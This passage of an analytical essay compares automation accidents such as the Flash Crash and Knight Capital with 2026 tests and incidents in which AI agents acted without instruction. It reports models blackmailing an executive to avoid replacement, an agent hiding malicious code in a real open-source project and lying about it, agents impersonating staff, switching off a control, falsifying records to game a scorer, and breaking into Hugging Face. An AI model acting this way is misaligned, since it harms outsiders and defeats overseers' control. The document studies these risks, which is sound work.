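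The SEC thought a second person checking the installation could have prevented the loss. Knight also had a warning the previous October, when it mistakenly used test data to trade in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. NORAD had made a similar mistake in 1979. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could also send bad orders. The SEC (2013) fined the company $12 million.

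### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's loss began inside one company, but the Flash Crash involved programs from many firms, and most of those programs were working as designed. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, investigated the crash together. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), begins by describing a market already under stress. Investors were worried about Greek debt, and buyers had been withdrawing all day from the market in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

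At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had once before sold the same number of contracts, using a mix of manual trading and programs that accounted for price and time, and that sale had taken more than five hours.

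| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The selling program starts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | It falls another 1.7% as fast trading firms pass contracts back and forth |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic rule pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| About 2:51 | The selling program finishes, while prices are rising |
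| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The first buyers were mostly high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second and try not to hold much for long. They soon wanted to sell what they had bought, but there were few other buyers, so they sold it to each other. In 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, and the selling program sold faster as volume rose.

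A hypothetical example shows the feedback. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program tries to sell 1,800 in the next. If the fast traders then pass contracts around until the volume reaches 40,000, the program tries to sell 3,600, although no new investor has arrived who wants to keep them. The program's owner presumably took high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but in this case the volume came largely from traders trying to get rid of the same contracts.

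*Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official about the inquiry, describes the fall in buy orders. In the morning, there were outstanding orders to buy about 100,000 contracts. That number had fallen to 15,000 by 2:40 p.m. and to only about 1,000 some four minutes later. Each sale then moved the price much further than it would have that morning.

Duffy (2010), chairman of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-Mini trades, told the US Senate that a price fall of 12.75 points in about half a second triggered an automatic pause. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). This gave new buyers time to arrive and stopped the fast traders from passing contracts around. When trading resumed five seconds later, the price had stopped falling.

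At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers halted the market by applying a rule that people had written beforehand. Nobody could have made that decision in half a second. The pause did not stop the selling program, which sold roughly 40,000 more contracts, over half its total, while prices recovered. The fall depended on the feedback, and interrupting the feedback was enough to end it.

A single pause that applied to everybody had helped that afternoon, but separate pauses at many firms did harm by removing buyers. Many firms that trade individual shares had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, and the systems stopped at different times. Berman compares these uncoordinated pauses to a stadium in which half the crowd stands and half sits, so that many people cannot see. Staff had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error, and many firms withdrew from the market.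 Some orders to sell shares were then matched with placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening.

Investigators still disagree about the causes of the 2010 Flash Crash. In *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the individual E-Mini trades and concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. They recommended more short trading pauses. According to Euromoney's *Securities trading*, several people in the market disputed that a large sale caused the crash.

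Intent in the flash crash is also less clear than it first seemed. The official report found that no market manipulation had caused the plunge, according to a New York Times summary quoted by Mother Jones (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that Waddell & Reed, the fund company that the press identified as the seller, said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets. But in 2015 the US Justice Department charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with fraud and manipulation, as Encyclopedia.pub recounts. Just before the crash, he had tried to mislead other traders by placing thousands of orders that he planned to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to two of the charges. His attempt to profit from false signals doesn't show that he wanted the market to collapse, and how much he contributed to the crash remains disputed.

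### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a general explanation for accidents like these in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that two properties of a system matter most. The first is complex interaction, where parts of the system can affect each other in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. The second is tight coupling, where steps follow one another so quickly and with so little slack that people cannot pause the process to think.

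A university is complex but loosely coupled, since trouble in one department seldom spreads before somebody can deal with it. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that in such systems, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw, and the damage will spread before anyone understands it. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from how the system is built, not because they are common.

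On this theory, adding safeguards may not help much, because each safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. NORAD's false alarms of June 1980 are a good example. To check that its lines to other command posts were working, NORAD regularly sent test messages that gave the number of attacking missiles as zero. A faulty component replaced the zeros with other numbers, so the test messages warned of a mass attack.

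The Flash Crash fits Perrow's description best. Knight's failure also fits it well, because the moved counter, the reused signal and the missed server arose years apart and were each harmless alone. The Morris worm is a weaker example, because Morris could have predicted the overload with simple arithmetic.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, replied that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few serious accidents. They studied air traffic control, an electricity company and the Navy's aircraft carriers. On a carrier's flight deck, even the most junior sailor who sees a danger may stop flight operations without asking a superior. Crews train constantly, check each other's work and report small mistakes. When a problem becomes urgent, authority passes to whoever knows most about it, and returns to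 senior officers afterwards. This answers one of Perrow's main arguments, that complexity requires local decisions, tight coupling requires central control, and no organisation can have both.

Knight Capital did the opposite of nearly everything high-reliability organisations do. Nobody checked the technician's work or read the warning e-mails, and the company learned little from its earlier loss. Patriot missile crews had learned to trust software that they should sometimes have questioned. On the high-reliability view, better organisation could have prevented both failures.

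Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The organisations that controlled these weapons had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, so high-reliability theory should have fitted them well. He found many more close calls than their public record suggested, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, radar operators in New Jersey reported on 28 October 1962 that a missile was heading for Florida. They had been running a test tape of an attack from Cuba when a satellite appeared over the horizon. In 1979, NORAD again mistook a test for an attack.

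These theories are hard to test against each other, because a supporter of high-reliability theory can say after any accident that the organisation had become careless, and a supporter of Perrow can attribute any good record so far to luck. The GAO report on NORAD partly supports both. It calls the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable, but says false indications of launches could recur because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions."

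The two theories lead to different advice only in extreme cases. Perrow thought that societies should give up a few technologies, including nuclear weapons and nuclear power, because no organisation could make them safe enough. In most other cases, both theories favour adding slack, as the five-second pause did. The same remedy would apply to the oxygen sellers' pricing programs described earlier.

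### Limits of this evidence

None of these systems could plan how to reach a goal or adapt when people tried to stop it. The 2010 selling program had a target, but it could not have looked for another market if the exchange had closed for the day. Once Knight's staff cut off its servers, the software did nothing to reconnect them. The worm comes closest to an exception, because Morris designed it to get round administrators' defences, but it could not invent a new method when people found a defence that worked. A system that could do so would be harder to stop, so these cases may make intervention look easier than it would be against a capable AI agent.

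Greater capability could also prevent some accidents. A trading program that took into account why its owner was selling might have slowed down when the buyers disappeared, and a better Patriot system might have recognised the Tornado as a friendly aircraft. The history of simple machines shows that serious accidents do not require a capable system, but we can't infer from it whether more capable systems will cause more accidents.

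The cases are also a biased sample. They are famous because something went badly wrong, or nearly did, and somebody investigated or talked about it. They exclude the many false alarms that operators dismissed in seconds, and any that governments still keep secret. Counts such as NORAD's five conferences and Patriot's eleven engagements are more useful than anecdotes for estimating how often safeguards fail, but they cover short periods and particular machines.

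A further problem is that nobody would be left to record an extinction. Suppose that each serious false alarm has either a 1% or a 20% chance of ending in extinction, and that there have been five of them. Humanity would have a 95% chance of surviving all five in the first case and a 33% chance in the second. But in both cases, anyone looking back would find five near misses and no extinction. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper and argued that it leads people to underestimate such risks.

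Other philosophers, including Teruji Thomas, reject this conclusion. They would say that survival still favors the lower risk, here by a factor of almost three, because it was more likely if the risk was low. In John Leslie's firing squad example, a prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired can reasonably suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death. The two sides disagree about whether one's own survival is a piece of evidence or a condition for having any evidence at all.

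Survivorship bias is less of a problem for catastrophes that would leave people alive to record them. RAND's study suggests that a nuclear war would probably not have killed everyone, so the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is some evidence that the safeguards worked, though luck could also explain it.

| Case | Enabling decision | Harmful instruction | Harmful intent | Final authorisation | What stopped it |
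|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Testing software on the live warning system | No | No | No | Officers who checked the warning against radar and satellite data |
| Petrov, 1983 | Putting an unreliable satellite system on duty | No | No | No | Petrov's judgement, and possibly other safeguards if he had erred |
| Morris worm, 1988 | Writing and releasing the worm | Yes for the break-ins, no for the crashes | Not for the crashes | No | Programmers who analysed the worm and distributed repairs |
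| Patriot, 2003 | Using a largely automatic system with a known identification fault | Yes, to fire at a supposed missile | Towards an enemy, not towards the airmen | Yes, at least for the Navy aircraft | Nothing, in either shooting |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Choosing a selling program that ignored price and time | No | None shown, though one trader deceived others for profit | No | An automatic five-second pause that people had designed beforehand |
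| Knight Capital, 2012 | Installing new software without a second check | No | No | No | Knight's staff, after about 45 minutes and a repair that made it worse |

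## Experiments on whether AI agents do harm nobody asked for

AI agents can look for another way to reach a goal when people block the first, which the machines behind the accidents of 1979 to 2012 could not do. Since 2025, researchers have tested which ways agents choose. They usually give an agent an acceptable goal, leave open a harmful way of reaching it, and count how often the agent uses it without being told to. The researchers make the enabling decision, because they set up the test. They try to leave out any harmful instruction, but critics dispute how well they succeed.

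### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment on 16 models, including its own Claude models and others from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. In the best-known scenario, the model managed email for a fictional company and had the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had a different goal. Although nobody suggested blackmail, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

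In another scenario, models leaked secret documents to a competitor whose aims matched their own. In the most extreme one, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and most of the models cancelled the automatic call for help in at least some trials. The harmful behaviour almost disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, so it was a response to those pressures rather than a general habit. Explicit orders not to endanger people or exploit personal information made the behaviour less common but did not end it.

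The researchers used the developers' ordinary models without removing any safeguards. They warned that the scenarios left few alternatives to harm. The affair and the replacement plan also appeared close together in a short set of messages, which may have led models to treat the affair as something they were supposed to use. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use, according to a version of its summary included in the survey materials for *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

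Francesca Gomez repeated the blackmail scenario in October 2025 with ten models and 66,600 trials. Without any new safeguard, the models used blackmail 38.7% of the time on average. When she gave them a way to report their concerns that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, the rate fell to 1.2%. The drop supports the criticism that the original scenario left the models without an acceptable alternative. It also suggests an easy precaution, since a company can give its agents such an alternative before deploying them.

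Later Claude models did much better on the original scenarios. In tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic found almost no blackmail, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, misaligned behaviour increased somewhat, to about the level of earlier Claude models or lower. The improvement was therefore probably due in part to better behaviour, though better recognition of tests may also have contributed.

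In other artificial tasks, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, and the wording of the instructions strongly affected how often they did so.

### The 122 British runs

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, observed harmful behaviour it was not looking for while measuring agents' hacking ability. It told the agents to break into a cyber range, a simulated network, and find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models on two ranges. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking, and had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools.

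According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorized. Two of these actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

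| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The most serious sequence began when a Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and mistakenly settled on a real software project whose name matched a keyword from the range (The Hacker News, *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing*, 2026). The project and its developers had nothing to do with AISI. The agent planned to add malicious code to their software so that a machine inside the range might download the next update and give it a way in.

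The agent spent 34 hours on this plan. The software was open source, so anyone could propose a change, but a maintainer, who ran the project, had to approve it. The agent hid the malicious code in a proposal that also fixed a genuine fault. When a bystander publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, altered the record of its changes, and used a second account to vouch for its own work. It then used the first account to thank the second for its independent check. The maintainer refused the proposal.

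If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have compromised other developers and anyone who later installed the program. The maintainer, who had the final say, was a stranger who did not know a test was taking place. AISI noticed suspicious traffic through its own monitoring on the morning of 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They found no resulting harm, but AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

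The figures do not give a reliable rate for either model. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%, but The Hacker News cautions that AISI's report does not establish that the two models faced matching conditions. The runs were also not fully independent, because later agents found and used accounts, files and offers of collaboration that one agent had left online. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* adds that the count is not a failure rate for commercial AI, because customers do not receive these models with the filters off.

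AISI found several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to wrongly conclude that it could not succeed without leaving the permitted area. The faulty prompt was only part of the explanation, because agents also left the permitted area in some runs where they had the information they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving outsiders, because such instructions had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well.

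The agents also never tried to break out of AISI's sandbox. They reached real people through an internet connection that AISI had deliberately left open. A purely technical definition of escape would therefore exclude the most serious behaviour in the experiment.

### The simulated attacks of September

AISI's next published test on this subject used simulated targets. On 28 September, AISI reported results for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, again with the cyber classifiers off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (one that compromises software to reach its users) on targets outside the permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

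Astra's rate is more than four and a half times Sol's, but Astra wasn't necessarily more inclined to exceed its instructions. The rate counts only completed attacks, so it also depends on how often attempts succeed. Suppose that two models each attempt an unrequested attack in 40% of runs. If one succeeds in three-quarters of its attempts and the other in one-sixth, their rates of completed attacks are 30% and about 7%. The combined rate matters most to an outside victim, but knowing the attempt and success rates separately would help a developer choose between retraining a model and restricting its tools.

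OpenAI says Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or bypassing controls, in realistic browsing and workplace tests. These are the developer's own tests. Both findings could be true, because an agent booking travel has fewer reasons to attack anybody than an agent whose job is to break into a network. But good conduct in office tasks is weak evidence of good conduct in a hacking exercise, where a mistake could do more damage.

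*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket, notes that OpenAI's safety documentation describes some independent tests with simulated maintainers in which Astra asked for permission to continue, received no approval, and continued anyway. This is more troubling than never asking, because the request shows that Astra had identified a step where permission might matter. An office that relies on its agents to ask before they act needs a technical control that blocks the action until somebody approves it.

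### An impossible task and an order never to stop

In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, tested whether agents would take unauthorised actions when their task was impossible. The agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon with its built-in safeguards on. The researchers asked them to find the official answers to ten problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, but the ten problems did not exist. GeekWeek's Polish article *Niewinny asystent?* (2026) reports that the researchers repeatedly told the agents "NEVER" to give up or stop.

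On 20 October about 40 agents began to probe Epoch AI's real website for administrators' passwords and confidential test records. Epoch's staff noticed and set up a "hotline" where the agents could write to them. In three hours the agents sent 487 messages, sometimes impersonating Epoch employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy address. These figures come from an Italian account, TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. Trajectory Labs discovered what had happened when it reread the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning.

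The two organisations then moved the test to a copy of the website. On 23 October some agents worked out that it was a copy, found the real site and connected to it. Trajectory Labs blocked that route, and an agent found another. The agents also used a shared store of software as a message board to exchange methods of attack. Agents had done much the same before the Hugging Face break-in, which was investigated by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

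Epoch agreed to further tests from 26 October, knowing that the agents could reach the internet. The agents made more than 65,000 further requests to Epoch's systems. Trajectory Labs finally put agents in an isolated environment with no network, where a simulated control kept the connection closed. The agents switched off the control in all three complete runs. The company suspended its tests on 2 November.

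Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that the agents accessed no private data. Epoch did not verify which model was involved, so the claim that it was Gemini relies on Trajectory Labs. The accounts also differ on the number of agents. *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*, from another Italian site, Punto Informatico, gives 80. Both figures could be right if 80 agents took part in the experiment and about half probed the site.

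Trajectory Labs stresses that it never told the agents to break into websites or pose as employees, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控*. But it did order them never to stop, and the accounts describe no comparison group given the same task without that order, so the experiment as described can't show how much the order mattered. Suppose half the agents probed the website with the order in place. The order would explain very little of the probing if 45% would have done it anyway, but nearly all of it if only 5% would have.

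It also combined the order with an impossible task. Separating their effects would require four groups of agents, with possible and impossible tasks, each with and without the order. The closest comparison is AISI's July test, in which agents impersonated people and attacked outsiders. In explaining those runs, AISI mentions persistence and hard tasks but no order to continue at all costs. Such an order is therefore not necessary for this behaviour, at least in Mythos 5. It is unknown how much the order increased the behaviour in Gemini.

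Even if the order to persist explained most of the behavior, it was no more a harmful instruction than the hospital's savings target, and businesses routinely give such orders. The experiment gives good evidence that an order to persist is dangerous when the task cannot be done, but it does not measure how dangerous the order and the impossible task are separately.

### Models as leaders in simulated wars

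Other experiments test whether a model's judgement in a military crisis is more dangerous than a person's. The researchers usually give the model the role of a national leader and a list of permitted actions, some of them nuclear, so it breaks no rule by choosing any of them. This matters because several governments are exploring AI advice for use in crises, and an official who approves a bad recommendation gives final authorisation to an action that the AI proposed.

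Rivera and colleagues published an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, in 2024. In each simulation, one model played all eight imaginary countries, choosing from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. The researchers tested five models, all now obsolete, in scenarios that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 that had not been through safety training.

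In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three more recent models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games. The models led rival nuclear powers loosely based on those of the Cold War, and both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention in public and chose an action in private. The action could differ from the announced intention, which let Payne measure bluffing.

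Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against military forces, in 95% of the games (20 of 21), New Scientist reported in February 2026. Payne found that large nuclear attacks on the enemy's homeland were rare but did occur. Threats provoked further escalation more often than they made the opponent back down. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to withdraw or give way, even when losing.

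The same model could behave very differently when the rules changed. GPT-5.2 was passive and won none of its games against other models without a time limit, but with a deadline it won 75% of them and was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. Anyone who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it a cautious adviser. This is a serious problem for approving such a system, because a real crisis will differ from every test.

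The games also included occasional accidents, in which the software replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and only that model knew it was a mistake. The opponent had to judge from the model's words and record whether the action was deliberate. Petrov had to make a similar judgment about his warning in 1983, but he could consult ground radars.

Payne's study had no human players, so it cannot show that people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) used a fictional crisis between the United States and China to compare the choices of 214 national security experts, who played in teams, with those of language models simulating such teams. The experts and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly. Older evidence also suggests that people are more restrained than the models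 in Payne's games. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examined records of American war games from the Cold War and found that senior players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even in a simulation.

These comparisons are imperfect because Pauly's players were officials with careers to consider, followed different rules, and played decades before Payne's models existed. Each of Payne's games also ended with a winner, which may have encouraged the models to treat the crisis as a contest. Escalation in a game does not show that a model would escalate in a real crisis. But the studies do show that a model can recommend escalation when nobody has asked it to be aggressive, which is a good reason not to assume that AI advice will be cautious.

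Governments have some incentives to give people less control. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which suggest that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system would carry them out, because people have less power to call off an attack. A government might therefore try to frighten an enemy by removing the person who gives final authorisation, while hoping that the system never acts.

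### Objections from artificial conditions

Critics object that the researchers build the scenarios to produce harm, that the models may know they are in a test, and that the prompts push them towards bad behaviour. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI made several of these points in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers who hoped for a striking result relied on anecdotes and read human motives into animal behaviour. They asked for proper control groups, clearer theories and less use of words that imply intention.

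The objections do not apply equally to every experiment.

| Experiment | Real targets? | Developers' safeguards | What pushed the agents towards harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Misalignment, 2025 | No | On | Threat of replacement, conflicting goals and few alternatives |
| AISI, July 2026 | Yes | Cyber classifiers off | A hard hacking task, with a faulty prompt in some runs |
| AISI, September 2026 | No | Cyber classifiers off | A hacking task with other targets within reach |
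| Trajectory Labs, October 2026 | Yes, in several of the tests | On | An impossible task and an order never to stop |
| Payne, 2026 | No | On | A contest between nuclear powers, often with a deadline |

The objection that the scenarios are contrived is most damaging to the blackmail study, where Anthropic partly accepts it, and to the nuclear games. Their percentages depend on the scenarios as much as on the models. If Anthropic had written duller emails, it would have found a lower figure. But an artificial scenario can still disprove a general claim. Before 2025, someone could have argued that a model trained to refuse harmful requests would never begin a harmful act itself, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute that.

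AISI's July runs are much less open to the charge of artificiality, because AISI was trying to measure something else and did not invent the software project or script the maintainer's behaviour. The test was still artificial in other ways, since the agents were assigned to hack and had no filters. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour and cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Trajectory Labs left the safeguards on but set an unfair task. None of these experiments combines an ordinary task, normal safeguards and real targets, which would provide the best evidence about everyday use.

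It is harder to tell whether the models knew they were being tested. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real before acting. The model committed blackmail in 55.1% of the trials in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. The simplest explanation is that artificial tests make models look safer than they are, but a model's statements are poor evidence of what drives its behaviour, and the two groups of trials may have differed in other ways. Eurasia Review similarly argues that, in investigations, an agent's fluent explanation of its own conduct cannot replace logs and the accounts of the people affected.

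An agent can also mistake a real target for part of a simulation. In a separate test by the security firm Irregular, the testers told GPT-5.6 Sol that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it access, and it broke into a real website. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026), OpenAI says the model thought the site was part of the simulation. AISI's evidence is mixed, and it cannot be certain when its own agents recognised that their actions were real.

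If the agents mistook real people for characters in an exercise, they seem less malicious but not much safer, since the maintainer would have suffered the same damage. An agent that attacked a power station because it mistook the station for a simulation would cause harm that nobody ordered or wanted, and it would have no hostile goal to detect beforehand. Trajectory Labs' agents cannot all have made this mistake about the website, because some identified the copy and then looked for the original. Even those agents may have treated the original as part of a larger test.

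A result that depends on a flawed prompt still applies to ordinary users, who also write careless instructions, set impossible deadlines and forget to mention what an agent must leave alone. From such results, users can learn to let an agent report failure and to state which systems it must not touch. Anthropic found that explicit prohibitions reduced blackmail without eliminating it, which suggests that better wording should not be the only defence.

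Making these experiments safer may also make it easier for agents to recognise that they are being tested. After the October tests, Trajectory Labs recommended that researchers use fully isolated environments even when the model is already on sale and the test has nothing to do with hacking. AISI has begun to restrict internet access and to watch its tests as they run. These are sensible ways to protect outsiders, but an isolated copy of the world is easier to recognise, and some of the Gemini agents did so within days.

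## Incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted without instruction

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI had not told any of them to attack Hugging Face, and it discovered their involvement a week after Hugging Face locked them out.

Most of the detail comes from two reports dated 26 August. OpenAI wrote one, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Two of the three work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

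### The decisions that made the attack possible

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a collection of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents were instructed to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other method would fail.

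To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without several safeguards that its customers' agents have. It switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking. It also left out the standing instructions to stay within their task and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds that the company had monitors that check a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) for misconduct. These monitors covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding, but not the evaluations in which the attack began.

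Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. Their estimate is higher than 22%, perhaps because agents sometimes obtained a flag in another way and OpenAI's scorer accepted it. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed with one another during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

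About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI did not plan to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Some agents had a far larger reasoning budget than customers can get. Agents that reasoned longer were more likely to join the unauthorised communication.

The agents had no direct internet access, but they could all use an internal OpenAI service that fetched software packages and could reach the internet. The service also let agents see traces of one another's activity.

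Most of these decisions had a sensible purpose. A test with the filters on would partly measure the filters, and persistence is useful in almost any job. OpenAI did not set impossible tasks on purpose. But the combination was dangerous because impossible tasks gave persistent agents a reason to look for another way to succeed, and no monitor was reading their reasoning.

### Warnings from May to early July

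The first signs appeared in training, on office and research tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked documents it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing file of protein data left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using what they had read on the message board. OpenAI reports that around the same time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access.

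This was the first chance to intervene, and it may have been the most valuable, because OpenAI was still training the models. A model that is rewarded for succeeding by a forbidden route becomes more likely to try such routes again. The message board and the internet connection were available while OpenAI trained the model that later led the attack. When the company reviewed one of the training runs afterwards, it found that agents had probed the surrounding computer systems more often as the run went on, and that serious unauthorised communication had risen sharply. Stopping the training in late May might have prevented some of this learning.

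On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym tasks gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, a Saturday, a security tool flagged scanning on the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the service as a message board and a route to other computers. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents kept their access for another week, until late on 4 July, when their traffic overloaded the service and it failed.

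On 5 July, responders found evidence of the break-in. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, fixed the flaw the agents had used, and built a new copy of the service, which erased the message board as a side effect. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand why it mattered, although one team had seen it in use in May and the responders of 27 June had identified it. On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations. It had repaired the software but had not removed the impossible tasks or extended its monitors to the evaluations.

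OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how far it was at fault. In the technical report, the company says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the summary it says they "should have". The stronger wording fits the events of 27 June better. The responders already understood much of what the agents were doing, the attack on Hugging Face was two weeks away, and OpenAI would have lost a set of test results by stopping. The company has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run, so the on-call staff may not have had them. Knight Capital had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system when its trading software failed in 2012.

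### The attack of 8 to 13 July

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, many of which ran for several days. On 8 July, some of them found new ways to reach the internet. That evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help in the rebuilt package service. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would also check how they had found the flag. Wijk and colleagues explain that OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it had calculated. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for deceptive ways to pass the check they expected, and some learned to falsify parts of the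 record of their actions.

The agents turned to Hugging Face mainly because they thought it might hold information about the scorer. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions. The two motives overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt could contain a solution and also show how the scorer had treated it.

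On 9 July, agents took control of a test application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for further attacks. On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Early on 11 July, agents obtained internal credentials from a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon they began running their own commands on the company's machines. OpenAI says the agents went from controlling part of one server to administrator-level access across several computer clusters in less than 13 hours.

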